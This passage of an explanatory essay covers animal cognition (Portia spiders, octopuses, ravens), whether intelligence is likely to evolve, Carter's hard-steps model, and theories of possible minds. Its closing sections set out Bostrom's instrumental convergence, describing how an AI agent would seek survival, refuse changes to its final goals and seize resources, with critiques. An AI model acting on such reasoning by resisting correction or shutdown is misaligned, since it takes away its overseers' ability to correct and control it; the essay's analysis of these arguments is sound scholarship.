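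These results show that the spiders remember something about prey they can no longer see, but they may not be remembering a route. According to *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, a spider on the tower looks repeatedly at the objects around it before it sets off. If it follows a walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the ground, it only has to remember where the walkway starts, because from there it can follow the walkway to the end. Cross and colleagues accept that *Portia* need not plan every turn, though they still call the behavior planning.

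Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, write more cautiously that spiders "behave as if planning routes in advance". They argue that small predators can manage with less brain tissue by relying partly on their bodies, webs and surroundings. In the detour test, the walkway could replace a mental map. *Portia*'s success would then be less like human planning, but the spider would still catch prey just as well.

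Researchers also disagree about which explanation to assume until they have better evidence. Mikhalevich and colleagues (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, argue against always starting with the simplest one. They think there is already enough reason to expect complex cognition in *Portia*, because it hunts many kinds of spider, which behave in different ways, and because jumping spiders have unusually large learning centres for arachnids. These facts do make complex cognition more likely, but a varied diet could also favour a large collection of simple tricks, so researchers still need experiments to tell the two apart.

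Other experiments tested what *Portia* remembers. After a shutter hid a lure for 90 seconds, fewer spiders attacked if a different kind of prey appeared than if the same kind did. Turning the lure to face another way made no difference. Spiders were also less likely to finish a detour if one prey item had become two, or two had become three, but not if three had become four or six. Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* distinguishes one, two and many. The spiders don't need to understand numbers as such if they can keep one or two separate objects in mind.

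Octopuses have taken a test a little like *Portia*'s. They saw food behind a barrier, entered a corridor with opaque walls and had to choose between two exits. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* reports that they succeeded about three times in four. *Portia* scored higher, but the two tests differed too much for the scores to rank the animals.

### Eyes and bodies in three lineages

*Portia* and the octopus both have excellent eyes, which may help explain why both are clever. In *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2024) compared 35 traits in 17 animal lineages and found complex brains and cognition in only three: vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders). Each had independently evolved sharp eyes, layered visual areas in the brain, and a body that can move quickly in three dimensions.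 They argue that sharp eyes gave the brain far more to process, and that fast, controlled movement let animals act on what they saw instead of mostly reacting to what touched them.

They describe the combination as the last of several transitions, each of which added a set of traits, and think many other lineages went through only the earlier ones. If they are right, advanced cognition has evolved at least three times, but by routes that shared important steps. This is a weaker version of the single-route claim, since it requires similar eyes and bodies but allows very different brains.

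However, three cases are too few to show that vision is necessary. People also tend to notice and test animals that respond to things people can see, so they might underestimate a lineage that did its most complex thinking about smells.

### Short lives and long childhoods

Biologists have often linked intelligence to a slow life. A large brain takes time to grow and fill with useful knowledge, and a long life gives the animal time to benefit. Hoffmann quotes the psychologist John Staddon, who wrote in 1983 that a small, short-lived animal has little reason to evolve much ability to learn. Apes and crows fit this theory well, but cephalopods don't, as this comparison from Amodio and colleagues shows:

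| | Cephalopods | Crow family | Apes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 0.5–2 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years |
| Parental care | None | Yes | Yes |
| Breeding | Often only once | Repeatedly | Repeatedly |
| Social life | Alone or in anonymous schools | Pairs and groups | Groups |
| Lasting bonds | None | With a mate | With several individuals |

A young octopus has to learn about the world without parents or teachers. Amodio and colleagues attribute octopuses' intelligence and short lives to the loss of their ancestors' shells around 275 million years ago. Without shells, they could move into many new habitats, where finding food and avoiding predators favored flexible behavior. They were also much more vulnerable to predators, and when an animal is likely to die soon, breeding early is safer than investing in a long life.

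The nautilus, a cephalopod that kept its shell, supports the second half of this explanation, because it lives for up to 20 years. Sea slugs are harder to explain, because several groups also lost their shells and have short lives but never evolved large brains. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains before they lost their shells, while sea slugs did not and relied on defences such as poison. This is plausible, but it means losing a shell leads to intelligence only in animals that already have fairly complex brains.

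More recent evidence also points to habitat. LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) describes a comparison of 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species living in shallow water on or near the sea floor tended to have larger brains than those in deep or open water, and brain size had no detectable link to living in groups. This counts against the idea that large brains always evolve to handle complicated social relationships. But shallow sea floors may offer more food as well as harder problems, and the extra food may be what allows animals there to support larger brains. Kiran Basava and colleagues, who made the comparison, say in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* that their findings are not causal.

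Ravens live much longer than octopuses but also develop quickly. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens a version of the test battery that Esther Herrmann's team had used with chimpanzees, orangutans and children. It had nine physical tasks, such as following hidden food and choosing the larger amount, and six social ones, such as using a person's pointing to find food. The ravens took it at four, eight, 12 and 16 months of age. By four months they had the full range of skills, and their results were very similar to those of adult apes on quantities, cause and effect, and the social tasks, but not on the spatial tasks.

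The sample was tiny, and one bird dropped out during the second round. The two people who had raised the ravens also tested them, which may have helped the birds on tasks that required attention to a human. One was the main experimenter for the first two rounds and the other for the last two, so the effect of age is hard to separate from that of the tester. The battery may also be too easy to reveal some differences. Pika and colleagues report that macaques and baboons did about as well on it as great apes, so ravens that match apes on it may also match baboons.

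In Herrmann's original 2007 study, children aged about two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. On the social tasks, the children did better than both kinds of ape. The children therefore came close to dominating the apes, but nearly all of their advantage was on the social tasks. If humans were simply apes with more general intelligence, they should have been ahead on the physical tasks too. However, the social tasks depended on understanding a human experimenter, which gave the children an advantage.

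Comparing species at a single age can also mislead, because their abilities develop at different rates and their ranking could change with the age tested. In a later study, researchers gave similar tests to children, chimpanzees and bonobos of different ages and found that the children's skills developed faster, with the clearest differences in social skills. Humans have a long childhood but don't develop every ability late. Among clever birds, parrots take much longer than ravens to reach the same stages in understanding hidden objects.

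### Predicting what an animal will do

Ravens and octopuses are both clever, but their ways of life are a better guide to how they will treat their neighbours. Bugnyar (2023), in *Why are ravens smart?*, reports that ravens meet repeatedly at feeding sites, where groups have ranks and social bonds. It makes sense, then, that they form alliances and keep track of one another's relationships, as *What constitutes “social complexity” and “social intelligence” in birds?* describes. An octopus that lives alone has no allies to keep track of, and is more likely to eat a smaller octopus than to form a social bond with it.

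Ecology can also predict differences between close relatives. Cross and colleagues describe a test in which jumping spiders had to escape from an island in a tray of water by leaping or swimming. The experimenters decided in advance which method would work, then used a scoop to make waves that helped the spider across or pushed it back. Seven species that hunt other spiders by trying out different signals to trick them tended to repeat a method that worked and switch after one that failed. Two related species that don't hunt this way showed no sign of solving the problem.

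The same was true within one *Portia* species in the Philippines. Spiders from a rainforest with many kinds of prey used trial and error more than spiders from a pine forest with fewer kinds, both in webs and on the island. Varied prey may have made the rainforest spiders better at solving problems in general. If so, ecology and general cleverness would be parts of the same explanation.

A rough measure of general ability predicts some kinds of behavior better than social life does. *The comparative science of “self-control”* discusses a study of 567 animals from 36 species. The animals had to resist reaching for food where it used to be, or straight through a transparent cylinder. Brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of a species' social groups was a poor one. Because all the animals wanted the food, these results don't show whether brain volume predicts what an animal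 wants.

Predictions based on an animal's way of life often fail too. Pika and colleagues expected ravens to do better at social tasks than physical ones because of their complicated social lives, and to differ from apes only on the physical tasks. But the ravens also performed much like apes on tasks involving quantities and causes. Calling cephalopods solitary can also mislead. Some octopuses live in clusters of dens, and mated pairs of one Pacific species share dens and food. A male cuttlefish can show courtship colours to a female on one side of his body while disguising himself as a female to a rival on the other. Cuttlefish have no lasting bonds, but deception is still useful to them because they compete for mates.

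Cuttlefish will wait for better food, although their short lives might seem to favour eating at once. Schnell's team suggests that this patience is a by-product of camouflage. Cuttlefish spend long periods hiding and come out only briefly to feed, so they benefit from being selective. But the danger they face could just as easily be a reason to grab the first food they find. Since the need to hide could have explained either result, the idea needs a further test, such as comparing cuttlefish with relatives that hide less.

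Even detailed knowledge of an animal's intelligence and energy needs can lead to a wrong prediction about what it will eat. Smaller octopus species seem to choose small prey, which reduces their time in the open, while much larger species can go after bigger prey, as an ecologist might expect. But researchers found that octopuses used more energy preparing and eating crabs than clams, and got less energy from them. When offered a choice, the octopuses still chose crabs four times as often. According to *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, early experience doesn't change this preference, and nobody knows the reason for it.

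## Whether repeated evolution makes advanced cognition likely, 1964 to 2025

Crows, apes and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, which suggests that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, but only humans have built radio telescopes. Biologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether anything like humans would appear if evolution started over on this planet or began on another.

### Accident or near-certainty

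The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson took up the question in 1964, when astronomers had begun to listen for signals from other civilisations. In "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", he defined a humanoid as a living being with intelligence comparable to a human's, so that people could communicate with it. It needn't look human. He thought the probability that suitable planets exist was fair, that life arises on them much lower, that it evolves in a predictable way exceedingly small, and that it eventually leads to humanoids almost negligible. The product of the four was therefore close to zero.

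Simpson saw human evolution as a very long chain of accidents. In Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*, the anthropologist Irven DeVore quotes Simpson's remark about its causes that "everything we learn seems to make them even more appallingly unique". DeVore also cites the biologist Ernst Mayr's estimate that more than a billion species have lived on Earth, of which only humans created civilisations.

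Simpson argued that another planet could duplicate humans only if its history matched Earth's in all essentials. A long chain of accidents makes any exact outcome improbable, including a particular species of beetle. His argument is a good reason not to expect *Homo sapiens* elsewhere, but a much weaker reason not to expect humanoids as he defined them, because many different histories might lead to a being of comparable intelligence.

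In *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about fossil animals some 500 million years old from the Burgess Shale in Canada, the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularized the argument that accidents shape the course of evolution. Many of these animals left no descendants, and he doubted that anyone could have predicted which ones would. He thought that if the tape of life were rewound to their time and played again, humanlike intelligence would almost certainly not reappear.

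Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, came to the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He argued that evolution reaches similar solutions so often that, once life begins, something like humans is close to inevitable. *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (Conway Morris, 2003), a chapter of that book, replies to Simpson and discusses farming and warfare in ants. Conway Morris finds these striking both as examples of convergence and because ant societies are so alien. The ants also show a limit of his argument, since they can farm without anything like a human farmer's understanding.

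The philosopher Russell Powell takes a middle position in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He thinks the body plans of animals may well be accidents, but that minds able to perceive objects and act on them would probably evolve again, because such minds evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. He is more doubtful about humanlike culture and technology. The biologist Richard Dawkins also takes a middle position in an exchange in Scientific American. He accepts that if humanoids were inevitable, they should have evolved more than once on Earth, so he calls them "fairly improbable". But he objects to concluding from this that they are so rare that the universe would contain only one such species.

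### How separate the repetitions are

The strength of Conway Morris's argument depends on how independent the repetitions are. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, use "convergent" more narrowly than usual, for similar traits that develop from different underlying structures, such as the wings of insects and birds. They call evolution parallel when two lineages separately modify a structure they both inherited, as birds and bats did with their forelimbs.

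If most repeated traits are convergent in this sense, lineages with very different starting points tend to evolve similar solutions to similar problems, and a rerun of evolution would look familiar. If most are parallel, they depend on an inherited structure that may itself have been a rare accident. For example, ten lineages that each evolved a wing by modifying the same kind of forelimb are not evidence that forelimbs were likely to evolve in the first place.

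Osvath and colleagues judged that bird and mammal brains had evolved mostly in parallel, partly because they accepted Karten's theory that the two groups inherited the same circuits. The brain studies of 2025, however, suggest that some parts were inherited and others were new. Osvath and colleagues also point out that genetic comparisons favour parallel evolution, because even distant relatives often share the genes involved. Octopuses are better evidence for convergence, although they and vertebrates both inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor.

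### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The fact that intelligence evolved on the one inhabited planet we know does not show that it was reasonably likely to evolve, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter illustrated this with a mousetrap in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983). Someone is losing wheat from a barn and suspects mice and rats equally. The trap catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, the mouse is no evidence against rats, because the first catch would almost certainly have been a mouse either way.

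Intelligent observers are in a similar position, since they can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. They would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors whether the chance of intelligence evolving there was one in two or one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer will see.

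Not everyone accepts this reasoning. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), which examines whether evolution's success shows that engineers could build a human-level mind, compares two rules for such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Before seeing their room numbers, they should consider heads and tails equally likely. Someone who then finds a number from one to ten should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would have such a number after heads but only 1% would after tails.

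The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before seeing a room number, they should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, and seeing a number from one to ten brings the odds back to even. On this rule, our existence is very strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it arises on half of all suitable planets, there are 500 billion times as many civilisations as if it arises on one in a trillion, and the odds shift towards the first hypothesis by about that much. But under the same rule, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that doesn't depend on this rule.

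### What clever relatives can show

Animals outside the human line of descent provide some evidence of how likely advanced cognition is to evolve. A civilisation must have had intelligent ancestors, but intelligence need not have evolved in other lineages on its planet. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, one that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with civilisations and another that it evolves on all of them. Civilisation doesn't depend on echolocation, so finding echolocating bats on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first.

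Crows, elephants and octopuses provide the same kind of evidence about intelligence. If evolving learning, memory and tool use from a worm's nervous system had required extraordinary luck, it would probably have happened only in our own lineage. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at least this part of the evolution of intelligence was not exceedingly hard.

The argument can't show that evolutionary steps before the common ancestor were likely, however. If nerve cells evolved on only one living planet in a million, but clever animals then nearly always appeared in several lineages, every civilisation would see its own equivalents of crows and octopuses but not the million-to-one event behind them. Shulman and Bostrom accept that luck could also be hidden in the planet's geology or in some obscure gene that all these animals inherited.

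The argument also applies only to abilities these animals have. A crow's brain may work in a way that is hard to extend, just as a program that beats everyone at chess can't easily be adapted to other tasks. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows and humans, or the common ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to build on.

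Wild crows pass on ways of using tools, but humans are the only living species whose technology builds up over generations. This seems to favour the view that evolving such technology is a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first technological species may prevent a second by taking over its niche or driving its rivals to extinction. Every civilisation would then be the only one on its planet, even where technology evolves easily. This could explain why humans have no rivals now, but not why none appeared before them.

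### Carter's hard steps

Estimates in 1983 were that evolution had taken about 4 billion years to produce humans and that the Sun would shine steadily for about 10 billion in total. Carter found it odd that two unrelated processes should take such similar times. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it never evolves on nearly all planets, and where it does, there is no particular reason for it to appear early. He preferred the second explanation, which makes civilisations extremely rare.

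His model assumes that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. Each has a small, constant chance of happening per year, and would on average take longer than T, the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing one such step by time t is roughly proportional to t, so the chance of completing all n is proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that finish before T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. Their average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), which leaves:

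expected time left after the last step = T/(n + 1)

With a window of 5.5 billion years and five hard steps, the expected time left after the last step is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for roughly another billion, so five steps fit Earth's history well.

The difficulty of each step doesn't appear in the formula. Shulman and Bostrom explain why with an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. For those who succeed, a lock that takes a million years on average would open in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, much like one that averages ten hours. The hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through a planet's history, however much they differ in difficulty.

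The formula also limits the number of hard steps. With a window of 5.5 billion years, the results are:

| Hard steps | Expected time left | Chance of at least a billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 billion years | 67% |
| 5 | 0.92 billion years | 37% |
| 10 | 0.50 billion years | 13% |
| 20 | 0.26 billion years | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 2 in a billion |

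If Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, evolution can't have needed a hundred hard steps like these. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. The model therefore implies that humans are rare, but not that a long series of improbable events separates them from other apes.

Carter first estimated one or two hard steps. Later climate research suggested that the ageing Sun would make Earth too hot much sooner than he had assumed, so he raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). His six candidates are the origin of life, bacteria that release oxygen through photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation.

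In the model, the chance of completing n hard steps is proportional to Tⁿ, where T is the length of the habitable window. With five steps, a planet with twice as long a window would be 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Stars somewhat lighter than the Sun are more common and may keep planets habitable for billions of years longer. An awkward consequence is that, if five steps were hard, most civilisations should be on planets around these lighter stars, unless something else makes those planets unsuitable.

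### Waiting for oxygen

Geologists can suggest several reasons why an easy process should have been so delayed, although Carter said in 1983 that it was hard to think of any. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each stage had to wait for Earth's surface to become suitable.

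Their main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's level. Open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably had enough oxygen for humans only since about 400 million years ago, and it probably reached the level needed for fire at around the same time. Earth was therefore unfit for humans for the first 91% of its history, however easily they might otherwise have evolved.

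Carter had already answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that the rise of oxygen itself resulted from a hard step, because living things produced the oxygen. Mills and colleagues reply that once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. Who is right then depends on whether that photosynthesis was unlikely to evolve. It seems to have evolved only once, which favours Carter.

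But a trait can look unique without being improbable. The first lineage to evolve it may crowd out later ones, or other lineages may have evolved it and died out. Mills and colleagues give the example of the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plant cells. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired such structures from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba had acquired similar ones separately, some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of these amoebae are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had arisen and died out a billion years ago, probably nobody would know about it.

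Mills and colleagues grant that the main candidate steps are spaced roughly evenly, as the hard-steps model predicts, and they don't claim to have refuted it. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas by adding delays after some steps, during which the next step can't happen. If the delays total D years, the expected finishing time for n steps in a window of T years becomes (nT + D)/(n + 1). For a window of 5.7 billion years and humans appearing four-fifths of the way through, the original model gives four steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit is about 2.7 steps.

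Observing other planets may help decide between these views. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find an oxygen-rich atmosphere produced by life, while Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Because oxygen can also build up without life, Watson recommends looking for methane as well.

Oxygen explains less about the final step, the arrival of a technological species. Watson considers this step unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why such a species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Even on Mills and colleagues' figures, the air had been suitable for some 400 million years before humans arrived. But this wait doesn't prove that the step was hard. If the window for technology lasts 1.4 billion years, a single hard step would fall in the first 400 million about 29% of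 the time. An easier step, with an average wait of a few hundred million years, would also be consistent with a 400-million-year wait.

### What has happened more than once

The number of known separate origins varies greatly from trait to trait:

| Trait | Known separate origins |
|---|---|
| Eyes that form images | Perhaps 40 |
| Complex bodies of many cells | At least 5 |
| Flexible learning and problem-solving | Several, including in mammals, birds and octopuses |
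| Tool use | Several, in much the same groups |
| Planning | Probably several, though simpler explanations remain for some animals |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 1 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1 |
| Technology that keeps building on itself | 1 |

The repeated evolution of mental abilities is good evidence that, once a planet has animals with nervous systems, some of them are likely to become clever. We can infer little from it about how often planets get that far, or how often clever animals develop technology.

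Mills and colleagues doubt that the last row represents a leap. They note that tool use, creativity, communication and passing on learned behavior occur in other species, and that anthropologists have struggled to find any single trait that explains human technology. But these traits could each be common and their combination still rare. Watson also describes the unlikely step as a combination of characteristics.

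Mills and colleagues also suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, and that *Homo sapiens* is the only survivor. Neanderthals, who made stone tools and used fire, are the obvious candidates. But they shared a tool-making ancestor with us, so they would be at best a case of parallel evolution, and would reveal little about how likely such intelligence is to evolve in animals as distant from us as crows or octopuses.

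## The space of possible minds and what it implies about goals, from 1984

Evolution has produced only some of the minds that could exist. In his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the whole range. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) starts from Sloman's essay and surveys ways to classify minds.

Sloman wanted to map the many ways in which systems resemble and differ from one another, instead of looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without, as many philosophers had. He thought the map would show a great many designs with sharp breaks between them, rather than two regions or a smooth continuum.

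*What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) gives examples of such breaks. Making a system faster is a gradual change, but giving it a notation in which phrases can contain other phrases without limit is a break, because there is no halfway stage between a limit and no limit. Another break separates reactive systems, which respond as soon as something triggers them, from deliberative ones, which can represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. The disagreement about whether *Portia* spiders plan their detours is largely about whether they are reactive or deliberative.

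By 1996 Sloman had paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", or sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. No design is best for every niche. A newborn deer can soon run with the herd, so its design is better for surviving the first day. A newborn human can barely move, but its architecture will keep extending itself for years, which makes it better for learning physics. Sloman thought that comparing two designs would usually reveal trade-offs on several dimensions, with neither design better overall.

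Choosing the weights for a composite score amounts to choosing a niche. Sloman's example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. He thought the test covered a tiny part of the space of requirements, since a machine could pass it and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner. When neither of two designs dominates the other, ranking them therefore requires a stated purpose.

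### Shanahan's map of consciousness

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up Sloman's phrase and drew a two-dimensional map. In the version published in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025), the vertical axis is likeness to humans and the horizontal axis is capacity for consciousness. A brick is in the bottom left corner, with little of either. The bottom right, for things that are highly conscious but nothing like humans, is empty, and Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability".

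To explain why this region is empty, Shanahan imagines something whose behavior is as complex as a whole human society's but which nobody can understand or find a way to interact with. He follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that words like "conscious" get their meaning from how people live with and treat one another. On this view, such words don't apply to something so inscrutable, even if we are tempted to think it might be conscious in a way we can't detect. He would therefore put it beside the brick, though the two might be far apart on a third axis for complexity.

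He places language models at the edge of the void. They use language much as people do, but he considers them stranger in other ways than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share our ancestry. He is describing the chatbots of early 2024, without tools or memory between conversations.

Shanahan leaves the void empty because of his view of language, not because anyone has searched it. Someone who thinks consciousness is a fact independent of our words will see no reason for it to be empty. Shanahan calls the diagram's purpose "purely rhetorical" and admits to assuming that things can be ordered along each axis. That assumption is doubtful given his earlier suggestion, in *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018), that a machine might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. If a mind can have some parts of consciousness without others, its position on the consciousness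 axis depends on how one weights them, as it does with intelligence.

### A dot in design space

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses the space of possible minds to argue that nobody should expect artificial minds to have much in common. He draws all of humanity as a tiny dot, surrounded by minds that are smarter than ours but recognisably people, then by whatever such people might grow into, and then by a vast region for everything else. He compares having a word for AI to having one for everything that isn't a duck. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later version of the argument, warns against picturing AIs as a foreign tribe and asking about their customs.

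Yudkowsky then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion specifications. A claim that all minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, as does a claim that no mind does it. He concludes that people should resist making either claim. When they do make one, they have usually imagined what they would do themselves in the mind's place.

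However, a generalization isn't likely to be false just because it has many chances to fail. There are infinitely many even numbers above two, and none of them is prime. A commenter on the essay gave an example closer to minds. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so none of Yudkowsky's trillion-bit minds could do this. The commenter conceded that rocks can't do it either, so we learn little about minds in particular from the example.

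Yudkowsky had also limited his claim to logically consistent properties, but it may be hard to know which combinations are consistent. For example, people who think that great intelligence brings moral insight, and that moral insight changes what one wants, would deny that a brilliant mind could care only about paperclips. Counting specifications can't settle whether these people are right, because if they are, no specification describes such a mind.

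The count is also questionable. Most strings of a trillion bits would describe no working mind, and a mind that needs only a billion bits would be counted an enormous number of times, once for every way of filling the other 999 billion. Yampolskiy, who treats minds as software, argues that there are infinitely many minds if their length is unlimited. "Most minds" then has no definite meaning until someone decides how to weight them.

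Even a perfect count of possible minds wouldn't show which are likely to exist, because that depends on how evolution or engineers produce minds. Similarly, hardly any of the roughly 10^141 strings of 100 letters are readable, but nearly every 100-letter passage in a library is, because people wrote it to be read. When MinibearRex (2012) reopened the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay under the same title, a reader called stcredzero asked about the far smaller set of AIs that humans could invent in the near future. That question is more useful for forecasting, and the size of the whole space doesn't help answer it.

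### Petunias, menus and shared desires

Yudkowsky had pointed out that animals, plants and bacteria all use nearly the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, and wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Phil Goetz was among the readers who objected in 2008. He agreed that the space of minds is very large but replied that sharing a building block proves little. He argued that sharing the word "the" doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play.

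Goetz's point also applies in reverse. Two AIs with no code in common could behave alike if engineers built them to meet the same requirements, just as birds and mammals have similar sensory circuits made from different types of cells. So how similar two minds are depends on whether we compare their parts, architectures or behavior.

A reader called poke asked why anyone should believe that the space of possible minds exists. Another replied that it exists in the same sense as the set of all integers. That is enough to talk about possible minds, but calling humanity a tiny dot in that space also requires a way to measure the distance between minds, which nobody in the discussion offered.

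A later commenter complained that Yudkowsky had ignored convergence, arguing that any highly intelligent mind must reason in much the same way, must be curious in order to learn, and will probably learn to cooperate if it deals repeatedly with others. This is a reasonable guess about minds that evolve in groups of near-equals. But a mind with no equals has less to gain from cooperating, and one that cooperates only for its own benefit may stop when it no longer benefits.

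LessWrong's *Mind design space* notes that we can safely assume a lot about a stranger, such as that they have the usual senses and feel happiness, sadness and anger. It attributes these shared traits to the evolutionary pressures on our ancestors. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to empathy. People predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are alike. He thought that sharing another person's feelings was a further product of our history as a social species. A machine with a different architecture might predict a person's anger as an engineer predicts how a bridge will sway, without feeling anything similar.

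This is a good reason not to assume that an unfamiliar mind has sympathy. But sympathy could have more than one origin, as the camera-type eye did, so its history in humans doesn't show that a mind with a different history must lack it.

### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two claims that philosophers could debate. He observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem utterly different to us, although their brains would look nearly identical side by side. An AI could have stranger motives than any evolved alien, such as a single final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

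Bostrom's orthogonality thesis describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Skill of this kind can serve different goals. For example, a navigation program uses the same method to find the fastest route to a hospital as to a bank vault, and a better program would find a faster route to either.

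Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that it concerns what is logically possible, and that giving an advanced AI a particular goal might be very hard in practice.

Even if the thesis is true, Bostrom gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers have succeeded in giving it a goal, it will pursue that goal. If engineers made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited human motives, though the copying could corrupt them. And even if nobody knows its final goal, some means are useful for almost any goal.

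The last of these is instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's version, achieving certain intermediate aims would help an agent with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One such aim is survival, because an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist. Another is keeping the same final goals. An agent that wants forests would normally refuse to be altered to want car parks, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and the change would lead to fewer trees.

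An agent doesn't always benefit from surviving or from keeping its goals. One that wants only to finish a crossword in the next minute gains nothing from surviving afterwards. And if others can inspect an agent's goals, it may do better by changing them. For example, it could come to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

Bostrom thinks these predictions become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But such an agent is also more likely to notice the drawbacks. Seizing resources helps with many goals, but not if it provokes a war the agent would lose. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to what an agent has some reason to do than to what it will do after weighing everything.

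### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

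Armstrong starts with famous scientists, whose politics and ethics varied widely. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii did appalling things while running Japan's biological warfare programme. These examples show that scientific talent doesn't guarantee kindness. But Armstrong hand-picked them, so they can't show whether intelligence and kindness are correlated.

Armstrong's main argument is that his opponents would have to accept claims he finds extraordinarily hard to believe. If no highly efficient agent could have a particular goal G, then a human society with huge resources and a million years to build such an agent would have to fail, however badly it wanted to succeed. No kind of training or evolution could produce one either. And if a whole society counts as an agent, a society determined to achieve G would be unable to pursue it effectively.

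The argument doesn't prove the thesis, since someone who denies that such an agent can exist will accept that every attempt to build one would fail. But it does show how strange the denial is for ordinary goals. People can already plan cleverly to make paperclips when someone pays them to, so anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why no mind could use the same skill to make paperclips for their own sake.

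Armstrong also describes a theoretical agent called AIXI, which would pursue whatever reward it was given as well as any agent could, though no computer could run it. The example supports the thesis only for goals that someone can turn into a measurable reward, and Armstrong sets aside how to do that. For AIs that humans might build, he claims only that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

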